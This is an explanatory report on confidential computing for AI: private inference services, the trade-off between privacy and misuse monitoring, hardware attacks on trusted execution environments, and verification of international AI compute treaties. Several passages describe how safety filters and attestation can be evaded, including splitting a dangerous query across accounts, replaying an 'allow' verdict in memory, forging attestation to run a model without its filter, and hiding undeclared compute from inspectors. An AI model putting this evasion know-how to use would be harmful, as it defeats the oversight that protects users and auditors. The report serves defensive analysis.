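Apple introduced a cloud service in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements for it. The servers must use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it, even for debugging. Technical measures must enforce the service's privacy promises. Apple's staff must have no special access, even during an outage. An attacker must not be able to single out a particular user. Outside researchers must be able to verify all of this.

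To keep users anonymous, the device attaches a single-use credential that proves the request is authorized without identifying the sender. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. Apple has since extended the service to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the same five requirements apply there, but that the full protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview period.

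Meta first used Private Processing to summarize WhatsApp messages and suggest wording. In May 2026 it announced Incognito Chat, a general chatbot on the same system. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), Meta promises that nobody else, not even Meta, can read the conversations, and that messages disappear by default.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Meta Private Processing |
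|---|---|---|
| Promise to users | Apple cannot access the data, and the servers delete it after answering | Meta and WhatsApp cannot access messages, and the servers keep none after the session |
| How it hides who is asking | Single-use credential and outside relay | Anonymous credential and outside relay, though some features later connect directly and may reveal an internet address |
| Software open to inspection | Every production image, for anyone, within 90 days | All programs, for eligible researchers |
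| What stays secret | Source code outside a published subset | Model weights and system prompts |

Google's equivalent is Private AI Compute. Gloria Z finds that the published designs from Apple, Google and WhatsApp all use attestation followed by an encrypted connection.

Some text still reaches Meta when a question needs current information. The model writes a web search query, which leaves the TEE unencrypted and passes through Meta's ordinary systems. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026), the system limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the queries, and users can turn searching off.

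### Detecting misuse without reading conversations

In *Meta adds incognito AI chats to WhatsApp*, Social Media Today asked what would happen if people used Incognito Chat to learn how to build a bomb, or if it gave wrong health advice that nobody else saw. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thought people's questions to an AI should stay private but saw a risk that nobody would be accountable for its answers, according to eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*.

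The objection can be put as an argument:

1. To detect misuse, someone at the provider has to see what people ask and what the model answers.
2. Private inference prevents the provider from seeing either.
3. Private inference therefore makes misuse harder to detect.

Gloria Z denies the first premise, because a program inside the TEE can examine a conversation without any person reading it. She proposes that safety classifiers check every request and send flagged material to a second private system, which makes moderation decisions under its own attested policy. Users could prove their age with a certificate from an outside identity checker, without the provider learning who they are. The software would also record metadata for each run and regularly add a summary to a tamper-evident log.

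Parts of this already exist. According to eWeek, Meta says that Incognito Chat's guardrails refuse harmful or illegal requests. Meta's white paper describes models inside the TEE that classify their inputs. The design hides even the volume of traffic to these classifiers, because an employee who could measure it might infer how a request was classified.

Automated checks can therefore block known kinds of misuse as they happen. On an attested service, an auditor can also confirm that the provider's filter is part of the running software, which she can't do on an ordinary service. Meta's public log has a separate category for the thresholds of its "integrity checks", apparently its content-safety rules, so a changed threshold would need a new entry. This is better than taking the provider's word, provided the implementation avoids flaws like those Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system before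 launch.

### What automated checks lose

Most conversations are harmless, so even an accurate filter mostly raises false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its filter catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- dangerous conversations flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- harmless conversations flagged: 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

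Fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would be dangerous. An ordinary provider can have staff read some of them before acting. If Gloria Z's second system had the same accuracy and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave 81 dangerous conversations and about 100 harmless ones flagged. But two models trained on similar examples will probably make similar mistakes, and nobody can measure how often either is wrong without reading real conversations. Users could volunteer conversations for review, but people planning a crime are unlikely to do so.

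Confidentiality itself prevents human review, because the system keeps people, including reviewers, from seeing user data. It also rules out most responses other than refusing the request, because they reveal something about what the user said. If the provider suspends an account, it learns that the account's owner said something the filter flagged, and warning a potential victim or calling the police reveals much more.

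A provider could write an exception into the attested software, so that the TEE releases a conversation only under a stated rule. Users would have a weaker promise, but they could check it in advance. The danger is that someone later widens the rule. A transparency log would show that the classifier applying the rule had changed, but if the provider keeps its models secret, as Meta does, outsiders could not tell whether the new classifier flags bomb-making or political dissent.

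Misuse is harder to investigate when it is spread across accounts. Suppose someone splits a question about a weapon into ten innocent-looking parts and asks each from a separate account. An ordinary provider might connect the accounts and read the parts together. Meta's software handles each request independently, and the user's phone sends only the conversation so far with each one, so no filter ever has all ten parts. Meta also cannot tell from the credentials which requests came from the same person.

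These limits come from the decisions to store nothing and to hide who is asking, neither of which is necessary for keeping conversations from the provider. A TEE could in principle keep encrypted records under pseudonyms and search them for patterns. But an attacker who broke into it could then read months of conversations, whereas a break-in today exposes only what the server is processing at the time. That added risk would not be justified for a service that summarizes family messages, but it might be for a model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon.

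New kinds of abuse are even harder to detect. Classifiers learn from known examples, and providers often find new ones by reviewing real use. On a sealed service, they have to rely instead on hired testers, user complaints and what they see on their ordinary services. These sources may miss some kinds of misuse, because people who know they are breaking the rules have a reason to choose the private version. Daily totals of flagged requests, with random noise added, could reveal a sudden change without exposing anyone's conversation, but they would not include misuse that the classifier had never learned to flag.

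How much these limits on oversight matter depends on the model. If people can already download a similar model and run it at home, a private service does little to hinder efforts to prevent misuse. The case for monitoring is strongest for models whose dangerous abilities are not available elsewhere.

### Investigating a fault in a sealed system

When an ordinary service fails, engineers log in to the server, read its logs and try to repeat the failing request. Apple deliberately removed these tools. It cites the risk that an administrator backing up a live server during an outage could accidentally copy sensitive data, and notes that ransomware gangs routinely try to steal administrators' credentials. Apple's servers have no remote login, interactive debugger or general logging system, and only log entries that Apple has specified and reviewed beforehand can leave them.

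In *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta acknowledged that monitoring and debugging can be at odds with confidential computing, but said that any large service needs some of both. Its white paper describes the compromise:

| What an investigator would normally use | What Meta allows |
|---|---|
| Remote login | None on production virtual machines |
| Application logs | Only messages that match an approved list, with sensitive details removed from error records |
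| Operating system logs | None leave the virtual machine |
| Crash reports | Reports without the parts most likely to contain stray user data |
| Performance figures | Totals for the whole virtual machine, at a limited time resolution |
| Diagnostic commands | A small fixed set, some with limits on how often staff can use them |

The list of approved log messages is part of the measured image. If engineers realize during an incident that they need another message, they have to change the code, have it reviewed, publish the new measurement and restart the service. They can then collect evidence about the next failure, but not the one they were investigating.

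Suppose the model's summary gives a patient's dose as 50 milligrams when the notes say 5. Monitoring like Meta's could show that the server was healthy, but the server would have kept neither the notes nor the summary. If the hospital saved both, along with the attestation report, the developer could load the same software and weights and rerun the request. The result might still differ, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

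WhatsApp users can export a version of this evidence in a report containing the request, the response and the attestation data for every TEE that handled the request. The reports are off by default and omit messages that are no longer available, which matters in disputes about harm. MyJoyOnline notes in its coverage of Incognito Chat that AI companies including OpenAI and Google have faced wrongful death lawsuits. With no copy on the server, a family bringing such a case might have only what remained on the user's phone.

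Leaving the records with the user works well for a hospital, which has a duty to keep them and can monitor its staff. It also works for an individual who wants to complain about a bad answer. It fails when the user is under investigation, because they can delete the evidence.

Break-ins are also harder to investigate, because the regular restarts that clear malicious changes from memory erase traces of what the attacker did. Apple's servers generate new random encryption keys at every restart, which makes anything previously written to their data storage unreadable. Meta monitors the host machine from outside the TEE for new programs, logins and changes to attached devices. This could reveal tampering with the server, but an attacker who exploits the model-serving program through an ordinary request might leave no sign on the host.

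Confidentiality rules out letting engineers browse user data on a live server, but it still allows some records to be kept. A provider could encrypt incident logs inside the TEE and divide the key among itself, an auditor and a court, so that none of them could open the logs alone. The provider could then no longer promise to keep nothing, and users would have to trust that the keyholders would not all agree, or be forced, to open the logs improperly. Apple and Meta have chosen to promise that they keep nothing, which is easier for users to understand and for researchers to check.

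### Secret code and outside review

Auditors need to examine the software that handles the data, but developers often want to keep that software secret. Apple has given outsiders the most access. It promised to publish every production image and part of the source code, and SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* confirms that it released research tools and a virtual research lab. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple offers up to $1,000,000 for the most serious flaws. Google Cloud says it worked with Apple to build open-source host software that outsiders can inspect for the servers in Google's data centres.

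Publishing the image avoids having to match a program to its source code, because researchers examine the same binary that the chip measures. But machine code takes much longer to read than source code, so a subtle fault could go unnoticed in the published image for a long time.

Publication can also come late. Meta normally releases its programs to researchers with each update, but it may delay a release, typically for up to 90 days, if the program contains a security fix that a supplier has not yet announced. Its virtual machine images expire within weeks, so a delayed image could expire before any outside researcher saw it, too late for an auditor who needs to check the filter currently in use.

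Meta's decision to publish code but keep weights and prompts secret is sensible for privacy. Gloria Z suggests that weights may be safe to hide if they act only as numbers in a calculation, and Meta loads its models in a format that cannot carry executable code. A researcher checking whether messages leak can learn most of what she needs from the programs around the model. But a safety auditor wants to know what the model will say and what the classifier will block. These depend on the parts Meta withholds, so the published files can support only a shallow safety review.

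Contracted reviewers, such as NCC Group and Trail of Bits, can fill some of the gap in oversight, but everyone else has to trust reviewers whom Meta chose and paid. Attested evaluations of the secret weights could fill more of it.

Protecting users doesn't require this secrecy, because a developer could publish its serving software, prompts and even weights without exposing any conversations. It keeps them secret mainly to protect its business, which is also why it wants to prevent theft of the weights. Safety filters are a partial exception because an attacker can practise against a copy of a public filter, such as Proof-of-Guardrail's. An auditor should therefore be able to examine the filter privately, while the developer publishes the code that applies it to every response.

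## Side-channel and physical attacks on trusted execution environments

Key release, attested evaluations and private inference all depend on the TEE keeping its secrets and reporting its software accurately. Researchers have repeatedly made TEEs fail at both. Each attack breaks an assumption in the design, such as that an observer can learn nothing useful from encrypted memory. The assumption that fails largely determines who can carry out the attack and whether the vendor can fix chips it has already sold.

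### Shared processor parts and induced errors

A processor saves time by guessing which instructions it will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the data can remain briefly in the cache, a small, fast memory that other programs also use. In 2018, researchers used this behaviour in Foreshadow, an attack on Intel's SGX enclaves. Someone who controlled the operating system could work out what data an enclave had left in the cache by timing cache accesses. The researchers recovered Intel's attestation keys this way, without physical access or special equipment. Intel updated its microcode (low-level processor instructions that a vendor can replace) and changed the hardware in later chips.

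System software can adjust a processor's voltage to save power. Plundervolt, published in 2019, showed that someone with administrator access could lower the voltage slightly too far and cause errors in calculations inside an SGX enclave. With some encryption algorithms, a wrong result is enough to work out the key. Intel issued updates that lock the voltage control.

Confidential virtual machines have had similar problems. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, and two attacks on Intel's TDX in 2024, Heckler and TDXdown. In February 2025, Google found that AMD's processors checked microcode signatures with an insecure hash, so an attacker could load malicious microcode.

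### What encrypted memory reveals

A TEE's encrypted data travels between the processor and the server's memory modules over wires called the memory bus. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded this traffic in an attack called Membuster. The memory addresses were not encrypted, so the researchers could see which memory locations a program used and when.

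An earlier paper put the cost of equipment for memory bus attacks at about $170,000, which made such attacks look impractical for several years. Companies that relied on TEEs often argued that these attacks needed a laboratory. In autumn 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two attacks that used equipment costing under $1,000. WireTap targeted SGX on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the method to the newer DDR5 and to TDX and SEV-SNP. In both attacks, a device called an interposer sits between the processor and a memory module and records the encrypted traffic. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) calls the $170,000 figure a vast overestimate and says a hobbyist could build the equipment from secondhand parts.

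The recordings are useful because Intel and AMD encrypt server memory deterministically. For a given key K, the ciphertext depends only on the value and its address:

ciphertext = E<sub>K</sub>(address, value)

If the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext. Suppose the hospital's weapons filter stores its verdict on each response at one fixed address. The codes below are invented:

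| Response | Verdict | Ciphertext, deterministic | Ciphertext, with a counter that changes at every write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow | 7A | 7A |
| 2 | Block | C1 | 19 |
| 3 | Allow | 7A | E4 |
| 4 | Allow | 7A | 52 |

Someone watching the bus cannot decrypt 7A, but can see that it appears for responses 1, 3 and 4, which means they received the same verdict. Since most responses are harmless, 7A almost certainly means "allow". Including a changing counter in the encryption hides the repetition by making the same verdict encrypt differently each time.

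SGX had stronger memory encryption on personal computers than on servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the stronger guarantees on servers to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. Large models need the extra space. Even the small model in Schnabl and colleagues' audit prototype, with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes.

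### From repeated values to a signing key

Repeated ciphertexts can also expose a signing key. The signature method attacked in TEE.fail uses a new secret number, k, for each signature. Anyone who learns k for one signature can calculate the private key, d:

d = (s × k − h) / r mod n

Here h is the hash of the signed message, r and s make up the signature, and n is a public constant.

The signing program works through k a few bits at a time, looking up a table entry for each group of bits. It doesn't write k to memory in readable form, and the table entries are encrypted. But because the encryption is deterministic, an observer can recognize which entry the program has fetched, and therefore which bits of k it has just used. Programmers often write signing code that takes the same time whatever the secret is, but this doesn't prevent the leak, which comes from the encrypted values and not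 the timing.

Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key from a single signing operation on a machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. The key certifies a chip's attestation keys for both SGX and TDX, so they could certify their own keys and sign any report they liked.

On AMD's processors, TEE.fail extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's Zen 5 chips have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the traffic on the memory bus. Some accounts, including the timeline on Unmitigated Risk, say that TEE.fail also extracted attestation keys from AMD, but the researchers claim that only for Intel in their own summary.

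### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than one stolen secret

An attacker who steals the key to the hospital's connection can read the hospital's traffic until someone replaces the key, but an attacker who steals an attestation key can write a valid report for any software, including software running on a machine with no protection.

Suppose an attacker has copied the encrypted weights from a storage bucket. She forges a report that contains the approved loader's measurement and sends it to the developer's key service. The signature and the measurement both pass, so the service encrypts the weight key for a program she wrote. She never has to enter the data centre that runs the model. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel chip, she can buy a server, extract its key at home and use that key to sign the report.

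WireTap's researchers extracted the signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. They then used a forged report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its data confidential in SGX enclaves, and the network sent them the seed for its secrets.

A vendor can revoke a stolen key once it knows which chip the key came from. It is unlikely to find out if the attacker is careful, because forged reports look the same as genuine ones.

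### Passing NVIDIA's check without protection

TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing without extracting a key from a GPU. The attack worked because the verifier relies on the processor's report to confirm that the software linking the processor and the GPU is in place.

With a forged Intel report, the researchers could claim to be running the linking software when they were not. They then presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer. Each report passed its own check, while the work ran without any TEE protection. They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software inside TDX. One was a front end for a language model.

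In the hospital example, the developer could use the same method to show the auditor a perfect pair of reports for model M with filter F, then run M without the filter on an ordinary server.

### Redirecting memory

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also uses an interposer, but its interposer redirects data. It builds on the team's earlier BadRAM attack, which used $10 of equipment to give the processor false information about its memory. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the new device behaves normally while the machine starts, then, "with just a flip of a switch", sends chosen addresses to locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros.

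The attacker can save an encrypted value and put it back later. The processor decrypts the old value as usual because the encryption doesn't check whether a value is current. This might let an attacker replace the filter's "block" verdict with an earlier "allow". WireTap mainly threatens secrecy, while Battering RAM also threatens the correctness of the TEE's computations.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Result | Vendor's response |
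|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Physical | $10 | Broke AMD's memory protection | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, DDR4 servers | About $50 | Read and changed SGX memory, and broke SEV-SNP | Intel: out of scope, but an integrity mode on newer chips helps |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical, DDR4 servers | Under $1,000 | Extracted SGX attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, DDR5 servers | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel reports, and stole keys from programs on AMD | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

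The costs cover only the equipment. An attacker also needs considerable skill and, unless they already operate a suitable server, has to buy one or get into a data centre.

### Attacks that need only software

Several attacks published in 2026 require no physical access. AMD builds its server processors from smaller chips joined by an internal network called Infinity Fabric. A separate security processor, which runs only AMD's firmware, prepares the machine for confidential virtual machines. It fills in a table recording who owns each page of memory, and the hardware uses this table to stop the hypervisor from changing a customer's pages. The motherboard's startup firmware sets some of Infinity Fabric's routing rules. AMD doesn't trust this startup firmware, because the cloud company may control it, so the security processor is supposed to catch dangerous settings.

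In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) of ETH Zurich found settings that it missed. Malicious startup firmware and a malicious hypervisor could together misdirect the security processor's writes, so that the ownership table never received its protective entries, yet setup still appeared to succeed. The researchers could then change the table and, through it, the protected records of any virtual machine.

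The researchers used this in two attacks. In the first, they started an altered virtual machine, replaced its stored measurement with that of an approved one, and requested a report. The security processor signed the false measurement every time. In the second, they waited until a virtual machine had passed attestation and then switched on debug mode, which lets the host decrypt the machine's memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, and the victim could not detect the failures. Over 1,006 experiments, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.6 milliseconds.

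Fabricked makes a genuine chip sign a false statement, so the attacker does not need to steal a key. The team tested it on one Zen 5 server whose motherboard accepts custom firmware. They did not try it on a commercial cloud, where they could have damaged someone else's machine. Cloud companies often use their own motherboards, so they would have the control over the firmware that the attack requires.

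The researchers reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD released firmware fixes for its main server processors between late November and mid-December. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published on 14 April, lists the minimum firmware version that a verifier should accept for each product. AMD rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10, counting a loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, even though the researchers could decrypt a victim's memory. The rating therefore understates the risk for a developer protecting model weights.

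The same ETH Zurich group soon found another attack through Infinity Fabric. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the security processor change settings that the hypervisor lacks the privileges to change. On Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips, they forged attestation and enabled debug mode every time, in 1 to 25 milliseconds. AMD acknowledged the findings and issued two vulnerability numbers. Giersfeld and colleagues regard the two attacks as examples of a wider weakness in how AMD's internal network enforces security.

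*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes another AMD software flaw, which let a malicious host interfere with a program's stack, the memory the program uses to keep track of its current task. AMD released mitigations and rated the flaw low or medium, depending on the scoring system. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on an older generation, EPYC Milan, that extracts the root seed for the chip's attestation keys. An attacker with that seed could presumably derive the signing key for each firmware version, including patched ones, so raising the minimum version would not help.

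Intel TDX also had serious software flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes five, the worst of which let a malicious host make a confidential virtual machine debuggable while moving it to another server. A key service checks for debug mode only before it releases the key, but both this flaw and Fabricked let the host turn debug mode on afterwards.

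Nobody has published an equivalent of Fabricked for Intel, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Schlüter and colleagues found that Intel's configuration checks were proprietary and undocumented, so they turned to AMD, which publishes more. AMD's openness probably makes its published record look worse by comparison.

### Attacks on GPUs and on the weights themselves

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100's TEE protects data crossing from the CPU but leaves it unencrypted in the GPU's memory. Tapping this memory would be much harder than tapping a server's memory modules, because it sits in the same package as the GPU. Blackwell GPUs do encrypt their memory.

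Three attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, use software to target GPU memory. They build on Rowhammer, in which a program accesses one row of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. GPUBreach, from the University of Toronto, corrupts the GPU's record of where data is stored, then takes over the whole computer. A hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach stops GDDRHammer and GeForge but not GPUBreach, which also exploits bugs in NVIDIA's driver. TechRadar reports that most systems leave this unit off by default because it slows them down. These attacks don't prove that confidential mode fails, since it is already designed for a hostile host, but they do give another customer on the same GPU a way to attack.

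*PAGE404* (2026) examines attacks between customers who share NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU. One customer could tell which of ten programs another was running with 94% accuracy, even though they had separate partitions of the GPU. This attack doesn't reveal the program's data. But if an attacker controls programs in both partitions, one can secretly send data to the other at 8,500 bits per second, with 1.5% errors. That is about 3.8 megabytes an hour, nearly ten times the outbound limit in RAND's example for protecting weights. A developer that relies on bandwidth limits should therefore not share its GPUs with other customers.

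Published attacks on NVIDIA's confidential mode itself are scarce, but few people outside the company can examine it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

Other researchers have tried to recover a model's weights by observing its calculations. *HyperTheft* (2024), listed in Unmitigated Risk's timeline, uses the same kind of repeated ciphertexts as WireTap. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovers weights from an SGX enclave using only software. The attacker controls the operating system and can use it to control precisely how the enclave runs. Earlier work had recovered weights from a toy network, or in special cases where the attacker knew the exact timing of every layer. *Guess My Weight* (2026) recovers a single weight from measurements of a chip's power consumption.

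These methods are far too slow to steal a frontier model. At one weight per second, copying the 397 billion parameters of Qwen 3.5 would take more than 12,000 years. Stealing the decryption key or forging an attestation report would be far more effective, because either one gives the thief the whole weight file at once.

### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD responded similarly to the memory-bus attacks. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of protection it had stated for its memory encryption in 2021, and that it would not issue a vulnerability number. After TEE.fail, Intel said its position had not changed. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

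The vendors' documents exclude such attacks, but Chuang and colleagues object that many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator, who has physical access. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain system, relied on TDX to keep its operators honest while handling millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that an operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit from other people's transactions without detection.

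The exclusion of physical attacks is easy to miss because some descriptions of confidential computing suggest that it protects against them. The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition of a TEE calls for protection against anyone with physical access. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists "someone with physical access" among the people who could read an unprotected model, and says that confidential computing "closes this gap".

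Intel and AMD never promised that their TEEs would stop an operator who physically tampers with the hardware. But if a TEE can't stop this, customers still have to trust the operator not to open the server and access their data. Intel concedes as much when it says that customers should understand the physical protection of the machines they rely on.

How much this matters depends on who the attacker is:

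| Possible attacker | Access | Attacks available |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same hardware | Their own programs only | Leaks between GPU partitions, and perhaps GPUBreach |
| A cloud administrator working remotely | Hypervisor, and perhaps startup firmware | Fabricked, BreakFAST and similar flaws on unpatched machines |
| A data centre technician | The hardware, for a short time | Battering RAM, if nobody notices the device |
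| Someone who buys a suitable server | Their own hardware | Forged reports, wherever a verifier accepts any genuine chip |
| A developer audited in its own data centre | Everything, for as long as it likes | All of the above |

For a developer renting from a large cloud company, the remaining risk may be acceptable. An attacker would have to get past guards and cameras, open the right server and plant a device unnoticed. That is much harder than misusing an administrator's login, which confidential computing does protect against.

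The best available defence against forged reports is to accept reports only from known machines. A verifier can keep a list of processors in buildings it considers secure, or require proof that a machine belongs to a particular cloud company. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adding such checks, and Intel says owners can use their chips' certificates to show which machines they control. A key service with such a list would reject a report signed with a key from a thief's own server, and connections diverted to machines elsewhere.

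The list doesn't help an auditor check a developer that owns the data centre, because it confirms that the machine is in a building where the developer can tamper with it. Inspectors face the same problem when a state hosts the machines they want to check. The auditor would also need physical safeguards, such as sealed servers, surprise inspections or machines in a building that someone else controls.

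### Which flaws a patch can fix

| Attack | Remedy on existing chips | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | Microcode update | Intel changed the hardware in later chips |
| Plundervolt | Locked voltage control | Little |
| The five TDX flaws | Updated TDX software | Little, for these five |
| Fabricked | Firmware that closes off the unsafe routing settings | Possibly a fault in how the hardware routes the security processor's writes |
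| BreakFAST | Stopgap fixes for individual causes | An internal network that may allow similar attacks |
| Battering RAM | No full fix on DDR4 servers | Newer Intel chips have an integrity mode that adds protection |
| WireTap and TEE.fail | None | Deterministic encryption, until new chips replace it |

Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption engine through microcode. New designs would have to encrypt a terabyte of memory without repeating ciphertexts, a problem the researchers say needs further work. They expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Programmers can make a program leak less, but they would have to protect every secret value it handles.

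Even a complete patch protects a customer only if the verifier can confirm that the machine has it. Intel gave customers the fixed TDX software between September and December 2025, but planned to start the process that lets outsiders check for the update through attestation only after publishing the flaws on 10 February 2026. In the meantime, a cloud customer such as a hospital had to take the provider's word that the server was patched.

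### Stolen weights and doubtful reports

A break has very different consequences for the different things a TEE protects:

| What the TEE protected | Can anyone restore it after a break? |
|---|---|
| Model weights | No. The thief keeps the copy |
| Patients' notes | No |
| An auditor's secret test questions | No, but the auditor can write new ones |
| An evaluation result | Yes, by repeating the test on secure hardware |
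| Evidence that the filter checked a past response | Usually not, although new reports can cover later responses |

Stolen weights remain useful to an attacker for as long as the model is worth having. Patching the server afterwards does not remove the attacker's copy, and the developer may never learn that the copy exists. Fabricked was exploitable for at least three months after its discoverers reported it, and anyone who had found it earlier would have had longer to exploit it.

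If encrypted weights sit in ordinary cloud storage, a thief can also copy them now and wait until someone publishes an attack that works on hardware the key service accepts. The developer can limit this risk by deleting the keys of retired models, because the key service then has no key to release in response to a forged attestation report.

An auditor has a better chance of recovering from a flaw. If it casts doubt on the evaluation of model M, she can run the test again, because she still has M's hash and her questions. But she can't go back and observe the hospital's server in March. If the developer could forge reports at the time, she can't tell from them whether the filter was running.

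A public log of attestation reports would reduce doubt about which reports are genuine. Someone who steals an attestation key in June can sign a report and date it March, but cannot insert it among the entries the log recorded in March. Reports logged before the attack became possible therefore remain useful as evidence. It is hard to know when the attack became possible, because researchers publish the date they found a flaw, and someone else may have used it earlier.

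Although an audit is easier to recover after an attack than stolen weights are, auditors still can't rely on weaker hardware than developers use to protect weights. A thief usually has to break into a machine that its operator is defending, while a developer deceiving an auditor may own the machine, have years to work on it and face no guards. Until chips resist physical attack, a signed report from the developer's own data centre deserves less trust than the same report from a cloud company with no stake in the result.

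## Verifying international agreements in data centres the inspected state controls

Suppose two rival states agree to limit how much computation either may use to train an AI model, and to run only models that have passed a safety test. Each then wants to check the other's data centres. The inspected state owns the machines, can open them whenever it likes, and may be able to order a chip vendor to help it cheat.

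In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies cheat together. The inspecting state is also a threat, because it may use the inspection to steal model weights, code and training data. Either side could build a copy of the inspection equipment and practise attacks on it in private.

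Inspectors have one advantage. A state that cheats on a treaty usually wants to hide it, and a single discovery ruins the attempt. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, under which cheating doesn't pay if

probability of discovery × cost of discovery > gain from cheating

An agreement can deter violations without inspectors preventing every one, as long as they have a good enough chance of finding a violation and other states are willing to punish it.

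### Three tests of a declaration

Most proposals start with a declaration, much as states declare nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The inspected state lists its AI data centres and keeps a record of the work they do. One entry might state that a server ran model M at a certain time, on inputs with one hash, and produced outputs with another. Gloria Z sets three tests for such a record:

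| Test | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Did the machines do the work in the record? | The entry names model M, but the server ran a different model |
| Adherence | Does that work obey the rules? | The server did run model M, which never passed the safety test |
| Completeness | Does the record include all the relevant work? | A hundred chips train a model that appears nowhere in the record |

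*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper not yet peer reviewed, uses much the same division. It splits completeness into two problems: undeclared work in data centres the inspectors know about, and data centres they don't know about. It covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

A cheating state will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to find. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a false entry and a 95% chance of catching a forbidden model, but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. The state will build the hidden data centre, so inspectors have only about a 20% chance of catching the violation.

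### The missing 1%

Attestation helps inspectors check that a state's declaration is accurate, because a signed report can identify the software and model on a machine. If that software also logs its jobs, inspectors can compare the log with the declaration. Attested evaluations and safeguards also help inspectors check that the state is adhering to the agreement. Both uses depend on the inspectors trusting the chip.

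Attestation reports can't show inspectors that they have seen everything running in a data centre, because each report covers only one confidential virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring. The isolation that protects a hospital's data also prevents the first virtual machine from detecting the second. The state could then show inspectors the first machine's report and never request one for the second.

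She works through a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, where 1% of the capacity does undeclared work:

- hidden capacity: 100 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second
- time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations: 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty sets its "strict threshold" at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The calculation assumes that the chips run at full speed, and at 40% of that speed the hidden work would take about 290 days. But in a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, 1% of capacity could reach the threshold in under 12 days at full speed. An error margin that is tolerable in a small data centre may therefore be far too large in a big one.

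### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues respond to these gaps with redundancy. They draw on existing research and 18 expert interviews to assemble six layers of verification, any one of which could in principle cover all three tests.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Insecure chips and untrusted suppliers |
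| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declaration | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Analog sensors | Sensors measure power use and similar signals, and trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work | Limited precision |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
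| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Outsiders can't easily check the findings |

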